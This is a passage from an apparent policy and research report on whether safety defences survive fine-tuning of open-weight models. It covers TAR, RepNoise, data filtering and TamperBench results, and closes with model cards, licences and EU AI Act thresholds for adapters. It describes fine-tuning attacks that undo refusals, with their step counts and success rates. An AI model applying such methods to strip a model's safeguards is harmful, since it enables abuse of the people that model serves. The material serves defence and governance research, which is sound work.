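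TAR kept biosecurity knowledge largely suppressed under fine-tuning attacks. Llama 3 8B Instruct normally answered 70.5% of multiple-choice biosecurity questions correctly, on a test where guessing gives 25%. TAR lowered its accuracy to 28.1%, and the average after 26 different fine-tuning attacks was only 35.2%. With RMU, an earlier method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 64.9% after attack. But TAR also cut the model's accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

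The results for refusal were much weaker. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time with the TAR model (the paper's text gives 61.7%) and 72.5% with the ordinary chat model. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. In the knowledge tests, TAR was less consistent against parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods such as LoRA.

Booster is a simpler defence that looks ahead by a single step. It adds a penalty to ordinary safety training, roughly

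λ[L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − αg)]

where L_harm is the model's error on harmful examples, g is the gradient of that error, and α is the size of the step. The bracket measures how much an attacker would gain from one step of harmful training, so reducing it should make each step less useful. A real attack has many steps, though, and a model that gives little ground on the first may still give way by the hundredth.

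### Scrambling the model's response to harm

Some defences work on the hidden states instead. Ordinary safety training may leave the model's internal grasp of harmful material intact and only steer its answers away from it, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings the material back. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove that structure with a defence called RepNoise. It minimises

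L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harm

The first term keeps the model good at harmless text. The second pushes its hidden states for harmful text towards random noise, and the third makes it worse at producing that text. α and β set the strength of the last two terms.

The researchers then attacked Llama 2 7B Chat with up to 10,000 harmful examples. At the highest learning rate they tried, a classifier's average harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.73 without the defence and to only 0.12 with it. Further safety training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection.

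RepNoise depends on the defender knowing roughly what the attacker will use. It resisted attacks even when the defence training left out whole categories of harm, as long as the attack data came from the same collection as the training data. It failed when attackers used harmful questions from a different collection or searched more thoroughly for attack settings.

The defence also failed when the researchers froze the first ten layers while applying it, so it seems to depend on changes to the early layers. That could matter when adapting a model to a new language, since ElChat and similar methods retrain the lowest layers to handle added vocabulary.

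The tests below include two related defences. Circuit breaking pushes the hidden states for harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones. Contrastive representation learning (CRL) pulls the hidden states for different harmful prompts close together, so that the model can't distinguish the prompts well enough to give a detailed answer.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

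Fine-tuning can't simply reawaken knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, after removing text related to biological threats. The filter worked as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive areas of biology.
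2. A simple text search flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining.
3. The strict version removed every flagged document. In a looser version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final training phase and restored the harmless ones, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

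Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier defences applied after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much this achieves, because their longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material. The test questions and documents the researchers used cost their original creators more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous data should be harder to assemble.

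The filtered models also did well on the biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

Continued pretraining for language adaptation is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 200 million tokens of web text per language, fewer than the 305 million used in the attack, and ordinary web text in Igbo or Nepali contains very little advanced virology. A bigger risk is that the filter missed material in the first place, because a list of terms drawn from English papers won't catch the same content in another language. O'Brien and colleagues mention the many languages of web text as one difficulty of filtering.

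### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and report that with token filtering their largest models needed 7,000 times as much compute to learn medicine. Token filtering also damaged other abilities less than document filtering did.

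Filtering can be combined with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. The suppressed model needed 3 times as many tokens as a model with filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as many at about a billion.

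These numbers are small in absolute terms. The largest suppressed model caught up after 2.09 million tokens, about 1% of the text that Yamaguchi and colleagues used to teach a model Igbo. With filtering alone, it took only 0.10 million. In the same tests, models needed about twice as much fine-tuning to catch up after token filtering as after document filtering. That is far less than 7,000-fold, so the two studies are probably measuring different things. Filtering also seems to work less well for a broad subject like medicine, parts of which a model can learn from other text, than for a narrow part of virology.

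In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues directly challenged *Deep Ignorance* in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They pointed out that the same model can be represented by different sets of weights that give identical outputs but respond differently to training. After a conversion of this kind that took little compute, the filtered model learned the attack questions about as well as the unfiltered one, reaching 69.3% compared with 68.9%. A similar conversion made the unfiltered model slower to learn than the filtered one.

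The team concludes that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own. That goes further than their experiment supports, since they trained each version in three runs of only 293 updates, compared with the original study's 10,000 steps. On questions held back from training, the converted filtered model scored 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. However, their main criticism seems right. A model that learns slowly under one training method may learn quickly under another, so a slow attack doesn't prove that the knowledge is hard to restore.

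*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on protein sequences with viral proteins left out. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, though larger models required more compute. Filtering seems to delay the recovery of a capability in proportion to how hard the missing data are to obtain.

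### Why filtering doesn't protect refusal

Most of the harms in earlier sections don't depend on rare knowledge. A model can insult an ethnic group using ordinary words and attitudes common on the web. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered text. Models trained on filtered text can even be easier to manipulate with prompts, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abuse in training to recognise and reject it.

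O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Refusal is also a tendency, so a filtered model still needs safety fine-tuning, which an adapter can weaken.

Bad medical advice is a different problem, because the facts a model needs to give good advice on pesticides or drug doses are largely the same ones a malicious user would want. Removing them would leave a Hausa-speaking farmer with a model that knows less and may still answer confidently. The medical filtering in the two studies above was only an experimental stand-in, but it shows what a model would lose under such a policy. Glarou and Jaggi's models became worse at biology as well as medicine.

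Teaching models safe behaviour earlier might work better. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares models that learned to reflect on safety only after pretraining with models that also practised it during pretraining. Further fine-tuning quickly erased the behaviour in the first group, but it lasted longer in the second. This approach directly trains how a model behaves, so it may be more relevant to language adaptation than removing facts about viruses.

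### How TamperBench tests a defence

Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers have usually found that the defences fail after a few hundred. The results differ partly because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. TamperBench, the test suite from Hossain and colleagues, applies the same nine kinds of change to every model. Six train the model on harmful examples in different ways, two train it on harmless text, and one disturbs its internal state while it answers, without changing the weights.

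For nearly every combination of model and attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. They discarded any trial that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its starting value, and kept the most harmful result from the rest. The limit matters because a badly damaged model can comply with every request and still be useless to an attacker. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

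The measure of harm is the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. A judge model decides whether an answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, while an answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875. An average of 0.74 doesn't mean that a model answered 74% of requests, because vague answers pull the score down. It isn't directly comparable with the compliance rates in earlier sections.

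### What the tests found

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their most damaging attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some smaller models scored lower, but mainly because their harmful answers were of lower quality, not because they refused more often. In a smaller trial, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 70B were about as easy to corrupt as the 8-billion-parameter models in their families.

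The table compares three versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the weights that each defence's inventors released.

| Version | Worst case | Average over malicious attacks | MMLU-Pro before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | 0.85 | about 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.85 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | – | about 0.18 |

TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, and after malicious attacks the model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But it lost most of its measured ability on a test where guessing among ten options gives about 0.10. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. When a judge model graded the answers, instead of a program that looked for a letter, the score rose to 0.24, still far below 0.45, which makes this version a poor starting point for a Hausa assistant.

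Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Booster, CRL and two others made almost no difference to malicious attacks on the two chat models. TAR reduced the average on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. Two more defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.10 and still left them highly corruptible, though in one case the training data rather than the method seem to have caused the damage.

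Some defences work better against a weaker attack. The researchers limited one attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and searched for the best settings for each defence. Booster then cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. At full strength, the attack raised every defended model's score to at least 0.82.

The weaker attack is relevant even to cooperative adapters, because scraped web text can include a few harmful examples. Booster might protect the model in that case. But 64 steps cover at most about 2 million tokens in this setup, and continued pretraining uses around a hundred times as many.

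Tuning a defence against one fixed attack also risks making it too specialised. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the harmful data, the training method and the starting weights one at a time. In many cases the defended model relearned the harmful ability almost as well as an undefended one. Most of their evidence comes from image models, with some from language models.

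The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly concludes that current safeguards typically fail across the range of possible modifications. These modifications include model merging, which developers adapting models to new languages use to repair refusals. Upstream developers seldom publish tests of how well safeguards withstand modification. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

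### Harmless fine-tuning

The two TamperBench tests that use harmless data come closest to language adaptation. The researchers trained each model on 1,350 examples from BookCorpus, a collection of English books, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA. Averaged over the two tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.35 for harm, while the CRL version scored 0.26.

CRL did this without lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score. Some of the difference may have existed before the training, because CRL can also make an unmodified model harder to manipulate. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of one automated prompt attack from 15% to 5%. The lower score therefore doesn't prove that CRL's refusals weaken more slowly.

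It's hard to say how either figure would apply to someone adapting a model to Igbo. Both may be too high, since the researchers searched for the most harmful settings and a cooperative developer would not. They may also be too low, because the training was small. It used 1,350 examples of up to 2,048 tokens each, or at most 2.8 million tokens, about a seventieth of what Yamaguchi and colleagues used for each language.

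RSN-Tune, a defence designed specifically for harmless fine-tuning, did worse than CRL. It looks for neurons that respond consistently to harmful requests, excludes those that also matter for general tasks, and trains the rest so that the model refuses. Hossain and colleagues found no sign that it protected models during harmless fine-tuning, whether they used their own version or the original code.

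TamperBench also includes a "multilingual" test, which trains models on harmful examples translated into French. The average score was 0.76, which shows that harmful data in French can undo refusal. The test doesn't measure the effects of language adaptation, such as training a model on ordinary French text or on a language it barely knows.

In other studies, some defences survived harmless training and others didn't. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on WikiText, a collection of English Wikipedia articles, which is much closer to continued pretraining than question-and-answer data is. This training didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the sensitive biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the new text contained nothing about the knowledge it was meant to block. Both results are about knowledge, so they don't show whether refusals would have survived.

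RepNoise's protection weakened slightly after harmless training. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues trained the defended Llama 2 on five harmless tasks, which didn't make it harmful, and then attacked it. After one of the tasks, the attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 when they attacked the defended model without that training. The undefended model reached 0.67 after the same task. Harmless adaptation may reduce a model's resistance to attack without changing its ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only those answers wouldn't notice.

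A newer defence called GSU kept a small advantage in a similar sequence. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports that after two rounds of harmless training on economics and ten rounds of attack, Qwen3.5-2B scored 5.1% on a measure of forbidden learning with GSU and 6.5% without it.

### Can a hardened model still learn a language?

A defence that makes weights harder to change could also make them harder to improve. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines trainability as a defended model's capacity to learn harmless tasks about as quickly as an undefended one. It treats trainability as optional, since a defence can stop attackers without it, but warns that without it, people who only want to do harmless training would be under pressure to undo the defence. People adapting models to new languages would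 be among the first to try.

One way to express the trade-off is as a slowdown:

S = tokens the defended model needs ÷ tokens the undefended model needs

with both models reaching the same level of performance. A good defence has a large S for harmful material and an S close to 1 for Igbo.

RepNoise did well by this standard on simple tasks. Given the same amount of training, Llama 2 learned to turn structured data, such as restaurant details or weather readings, into sentences as well with the defence as without it. On one of the five tasks, both versions improved from about 0.2 to 0.83 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. But these tasks were in a language Llama 2 already knew, so they required far less new learning than a language with unfamiliar words, grammar and perhaps script.

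At the other extreme, some developers want to prevent fine-tuning altogether. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a model whose weights are locked so that it learns more slowly when fine-tuned and stops improving sooner. The ordinary model matched the locked model's best result with 4.8 times fewer tokens, then surpassed it. A locked model would be of little use even to cooperative people who want to adapt it to a new language.

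Even a moderate slowdown could hurt people adapting a model to a new language more than it hurts attackers. If Igbo took 4.8 times as much text to learn, an adapter who had needed 200 million tokens would need 960 million, and that much written Igbo may not be available. An attacker can often just pay for more computing, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Adapters could repeat the text they have, which would make up some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

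No published experiment appears to have continued pretraining a defended language model in a new language. The closest test involving different languages is *SPQR* (2025), which fine-tuned protected image generators on harmless data in several languages. Only one of the protection methods became more robust after training on Arabic. Image generators differ too much from chat models for this to be much evidence about whether a chat model would refuse harmful requests in Hausa, but the study shows that such a test is practical.

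TAR's objective gives some reason for concern. Its second term checks how well the model handles harmless text at the current weights, but nothing in the formula rewards the ability to learn more. Simulated attacks could therefore teach the model to resist training in general. An upstream developer could guard against this by adding a third term:

λ_adapt · E[L_new(adapt(θ))]

Here adapt(θ) is the weights after a short run of harmless training in a new language, and L_new is the remaining error in that language. During training, the developer would simulate both helpful adaptation and harmful retraining, and look for weights that allow the first and resist the second. This would make training more expensive, and the few languages simulated might not represent the rest.

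A first test could use existing defences. The CRL and TAR versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct are public, and Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted models of similar size mostly on a single graphics processor. A team could train both versions and the undefended original on the same Hausa text, then compare their reading and translation as well as their refusals in English and Hausa. CRL is the more promising candidate because it reduces the model's ability only slightly before adaptation begins.

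## What model cards, licences and EU law say about modified models

Developers who adapt a model can't yet rely on tamper-resistant training to protect its refusals, so they need to know how the original model learned to refuse and how easily further training undoes this. Model cards, the documents published alongside models, seldom include this information. Licences and use policies mostly govern how people use a model, not whether an adapted version is safe. Under EU guidelines, a developer who adapts a model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original, and a typical language adaptation uses less than 1%.

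### What model cards leave out

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models.

| What the model came with | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
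| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

The figure for safety fields is probably too high. The researchers measured safety content by searching the cards for keywords, some of them very broad. "Capabilities" counts as discussion of both information security and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so a card that praises a model's coding capabilities would match both topics. These were the study's two most common safety topics, with 288 and 256 models. If the 75.2% comes from the same search, it includes cards that never mention a safety risk.

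The figure for use policies depends on whether Alibaba's usage policy is counted for its Qwen models, which make up 96 of the 500. Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Their choice is reasonable, since people can't follow a policy they have no reason to know about. Counting it would almost double the share to 40.4%.

Even the cards that discuss safety often lack the information that someone adapting the model needs. A typical card warns that the model may produce harmful content without explaining how the developer tested it, what failures they found or which kinds of prompts made safety worse. Chae and colleagues also found that cards rarely disclose where a model's safety behaviour came from. Many developers train on text generated by another company's model, or use another model to rate answers, and the new model may pick up that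 model's refusal behaviour.

These details affect which protective methods an adapter can use. A chat vector requires the matching base model, and replay worked best with examples from the original safety training. An adapter who knew that a model had learned to refuse from English examples only would also have good reason to test it in Hausa first.

Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a model card contained, so popularity is a poor guide to how well a developer documents a model. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Qwen. But keyword counts are a weak measure of quality, because a long list of generic warnings would score well.

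The study also covers only the most popular models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. A Hausa or Nepali adaptation with a few hundred downloads is unlikely to appear in the top 500, so the study doesn't show how well the developers of such adaptations document their work.

### Why licences and use policies conflict

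Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let people use, change and redistribute software for almost any purpose. Developers now apply them to models too, and 61.4% of the 500 models had one. An acceptable use policy lists purposes for which people may not use a model. A developer who attaches both to the same model tries to prohibit some of the uses that the licence allows.

Chae and colleagues argue that the licence will often prevail over a separate use policy. Apache 2.0 lists all its conditions for redistribution, and none of them limits use. It also takes effect without the user's agreement, whereas a separate policy generally binds people only if they have accepted it or had fair notice of it. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. The licence may also be legally weak, because open-source licences rely on copyright, which requires a human author,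 and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify.

The table shows how four model families handle this, based on Chae and colleagues' comparison.

| Model family | Where the use policy appears | Response to violations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | In Meta's own licence | Ends the licence |
| Gemma | In Google's terms of use | Restricts use |
| DeepSeek | Attached to DeepSeek's own licence | Restricts use |
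| Qwen | On a separate web page; the models are mostly under Apache 2.0 | Warnings, removal and other steps |

Llama's policy is probably the easiest of these to enforce, because it is part of the licence, and Qwen's is probably the hardest. Gemma's position is less clear, because Chae and colleagues describe its policy as part of the terms of use in one place and as a separate document in another. That difference could decide whether the policy binds someone who adapts the model.

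All four policies prohibit using a model for harm, illegal activity or deception. None of the restrictions compared requires anyone adapting a model to check that it still refuses harmful requests after training in a new language. A clinic could therefore follow every restriction and still release a Hausa assistant that refuses nothing.

Apache 2.0 requires anyone who distributes a modified model to include the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they changed. It doesn't mention languages or safety testing. Someone who adapts a Qwen model released under Apache 2.0 must therefore disclose that they changed the weights, but doesn't have to explain how the change affected the model's behaviour.

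Licence terms can also accumulate. DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned from the outputs of a larger model, are covered by both the MIT licence and the licences of the models they started from. Someone adapting one of them to Sinhala has to find and follow both sets of terms.

Even clear terms are hard to enforce once people have downloaded the weights. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Anyone who downloads that copy may never learn about the restrictions.

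Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that would include a use policy borrowed from Llama 4. Developers could end the licence of anyone who seriously breached it. People who released modified models would have to record the change in a model card, which would help later users. Other terms would be harder on small adapters, who would have to start their model's name with the original model's name. They would also have to cover the original developer's legal costs if they used the model in a country where local law restricts it because of its training data, and a volunteer group could hardly afford to promise that.

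### A safety card for adapted models

To fill the gaps in model cards, Chae and colleagues designed a separate safety card. It asks for:

- the model's origins, including any continued pretraining, merging or use of another model's outputs
- each stage of safety training, and whether people or other models supplied the feedback
- how the model responded to direct requests, rewordings, role-play and long conversations, along with the size of the test and who judged the answers
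- known failures and anything the developer didn't test.

The card also tells people who modify a model that its safety results apply only to the original release. They should retest their own version, at least by spot-checking the main risks, and update or replace the card.

Someone adapting a model to a new language could easily fill in most of this. For the Igbo version of Olmo 3 that Yamaguchi and colleagues made by training all the weights, some entries might read as follows.

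| Item on the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original model | Olmo 3 7B Instruct |
| Continued pretraining | Yes, about 200 million tokens |
| Merging | No |
| Safety compared with the original | English score 78.6% before, 77.8% after |
| Safety across languages | Not systematically tested |

The last entry is the most useful one, because a school or clinic would learn from it that nobody had checked how the model answers harmful requests in Igbo. But the card covers languages only in two tick boxes, one for untested cross-lingual behaviour and one for resistance to attempts to get around refusals through translation. Whoever adapts the model needs to report refusal and comprehension separately for each language, because a gibberish reply to a harmful request can be mistaken for a safe one. Two more lines in the card would be enough for this.

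Chae and colleagues make standard safety benchmarks optional and put more emphasis on a model's origins, because they argue that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing what influenced it. For adapted models, test results seem at least as important. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiments, the same harmless data made one model refuse less and another refuse more, and nobody could have predicted this from either model's history.

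Developers fill in these cards themselves and have reasons to present their models favourably. Mandatory disclosure also has a poor record in consumer law, where people seldom read the notices. Chae and colleagues reply that people who read model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers, and that independent audits and checks by hosting websites could make the cards more reliable. The first point is plausible for software companies, but a teacher choosing a Nepali chatbot is much closer to an ordinary consumer. The proposal is also untested, and Chae and colleagues leave measuring its effect on misuse to future work.

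### When an adapter becomes a provider in EU law

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is normally whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat a model as general-purpose if it generates language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

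Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical test in the guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning and adaptation won't reach.

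For the kind of language model that people usually adapt, the guidelines allow a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model trains on it. Suppose an upstream developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. An adapter who trains all the parameters on another 50 billion tokens uses about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. P is the same in both cases, so it cancels out:

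share of original compute = 50 billion / 15 trillion ≈ 0.33%

Whoever adapts the model would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many, to reach the threshold. No low-resource language has anything like that much text. Yamaguchi and colleagues' 200 million tokens of Igbo come to about 0.003% of Olmo 3's original training, or a ten-thousandth of that model's threshold. LoRA also uses less compute per token, because it doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights.

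Even Jais 3 is probably below the limit. Its continued pretraining and fine-tuning used about 246 billion tokens in total. That would exceed a third of the original training only if the K2 Horizon models had been trained on fewer than about 740 billion tokens, which would be very few for a recent model. The guidelines also treat later training by the original provider as part of the same model's development. The institute that led the work on Jais 3 also built K2 Horizon, so Jais 3's training may not count as a modification by someone else.

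The threshold can be much lower if the upstream developer keeps its training compute secret and the adapter can't estimate it. The guidelines then use a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a systemic-risk model. For a model with 70 billion parameters and no systemic-risk classification, an adapter would reach the lower limit after training on about 79 billion tokens. If the adapter knew that the model had originally been trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit would be 5 trillion.

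The guidelines are less clear about how to count compute for a merged model. For systemic-risk models, they include the compute used to train the weights being combined. They don't specify whether someone who adapts a model by adding a chat vector must count the upstream developer's chat training as part of the modification. This wouldn't matter for most models, since chat training normally takes far less compute than pretraining.

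### What the threshold means for adapters

Someone in the EU who does an ordinary language adaptation of a model therefore has no duties as a model provider. If they build the model into a chatbot and offer it in the EU, they may still be the provider of an AI system, and separate rules apply to AI systems.

The AI Act can also apply to developers outside the EU. The European Commission counts a model's first upload to a public website as placing it on the market if people in the EU can download it directly and the release is part of a commercial activity, even if the download is free. A company in Lagos could therefore become a provider, but only if it passed the same compute threshold. The guidelines interpret only the AI Act, and the company would also have to follow Nigerian law.

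An adapter who passes the threshold has limited duties. They must document their changes, have a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of those data. An adapter based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The duties to document changes and appoint a representative do not apply if the model poses no systemic risk and the adapter releases it free of charge under an open-source licence, with enough information to use it. The adapter must still have the copyright policy and publish the data summary, but neither would reveal that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

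Only models with open licences qualify for the exemption. A licence that limits use to research, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, doesn't count as open. The Commission allows specific safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly. A short use policy aimed at serious dangers might therefore be compatible with the exemption, but a long one that bans many ordinary uses might not be.

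For most adapted models, the EU's rules on general-purpose AI don't require the original developer or the adapters to test whether the new version refuses harmful requests. This is true of the Igbo version of Olmo 3 7B. The original model probably counts as general-purpose because its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but it is well below the threshold for systemic risk and has an open licence, so its developer doesn't have to give adapters safety documentation. The people who taught it Igbo don't count as providers.

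Compute is also a poor measure of how much safety a modification removes. In Hawkins and colleagues' tests, training on just 1,000 harmless examples weakened Gemma-3-1B's refusals. An adapter who trained on trillions of tokens and mixed in good safety examples could pass the threshold with a safer model than the original. The Commission chose compute because developers can estimate it easily, but acknowledges that it is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. It also expects more modifications to reach the threshold in future and may change its approach.

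For the very largest models, those with systemic risk, the Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above the threshold. This suggests that the provider should anticipate smaller modifications, including a typical language adaptation, when it assesses the model's risks. But systemic risks are large-scale dangers to society, and they wouldn't normally include bad advice in Hausa to one farmer.

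*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently, so an adapter near the threshold would need legal advice, though one at 0.33% almost certainly wouldn't.

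California's law on frontier AI is even less relevant to language adapters. It requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks if they have annual revenue above $500 million and their models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Chae and colleagues note that most open-weight models fall outside it.

### Options for regulating modified models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways governments could respond to people modifying models: rules for those people, rules for the original developers, and a lighter approach based on guidance and existing liability law. The paper focuses on the EU and the UK and dates from March 2025, before the Commission published its threshold.

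Rules for adapters would place the duty on the people who change the model and can test the effects. A government could require them to check the modified model for new dangerous capabilities and to report incidents. But there are many adapters, from individuals to large companies, and the costs would burden the smallest most. Adapters may also know too little about the original model to judge the risks. Williams and colleagues would limit any such rules to people likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The EU's compute threshold instead selects the people who do the most training.

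A test for dangerous capabilities would also miss much of the problem with language adaptation, because a model that has learned Igbo may know no more about weapons than before and still answer requests it used to refuse. A short test of refusals in English and Igbo, run before and after adaptation, would be cheaper and more relevant.

Rules for upstream developers would affect far fewer organisations, most of them with more money and staff. Governments could require these developers to build in safeguards or limit how others modify their models. Williams and colleagues doubt that such rules would address every risk, because developers can't predict every modification and a regulator might have no way to intervene when a safeguard failed. They also warn that the rules could make developers too restrictive.

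Open weights make both problems worse. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data and refuse a job, but it can't limit what people do with a copy on their own computers. Safeguards meant to survive such changes have mostly failed in tests. An upstream developer liable for every modified copy might reasonably stop publishing base models or lock the weights against further training. Either would hurt adapters who act in good faith. A duty to disclose how the model learned to refuse would be easier to meet, since it doesn't depend on controlling the model after release.

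Under the lighter approach, governments would pass no new rules for modified models, but would publish voluntary advice or explain how liability law applies to people who modify them. This would place little burden on small adapters, but it might not reduce the risks enough, and a court case begins only after someone has been harmed.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both upstream developers and the people who modify their models. They think any rules for upstream developers should include some duties concerning modification, and that governments should be ready to add targeted rules for modifiers if serious risks remain. This order suits language adaptation quite well, because a cooperative adapter with clear instructions and a free test set may not need a legal duty.

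The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in 2026. It states that people who adapt models, websites that host them and organisations that deploy them each need their own safety processes, because the original developer's controls stop at release. But it doesn't settle who should be responsible for the result when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. Z.AI has a direct interest in that question because it releases open-weight models itself.

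The framework lists the accidental loss of refusals through ordinary fine-tuning as a separate risk, but it's written for models near the frontier. For models well below that level, it recommends only lighter measures, such as simple evaluations and community self-regulation. Most of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that people adapt to African and South Asian languages would be in this group. Lighter measures make sense for weapons risks, since small models add little to what is already available, but they make less sense for medical advice or ethnic abuse, where a weak model can do harm because it's the only one that works in the language.

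Hosting websites may be the most practical place to begin. According to the framework, outsiders can already inspect models and their documents there, and China's national cybersecurity standards committee wants open-source communities to help inform users of the security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model. Chae and colleagues suggest that websites could automatically carry over information about a model's origins when someone uploads a modified version. A developer adapting the model to a new language would then find most of the safety card filled in, and would mainly have to add what changed and whether anyone had tested refusals in that language.

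## What upstream developers and Global South adapters owe each other

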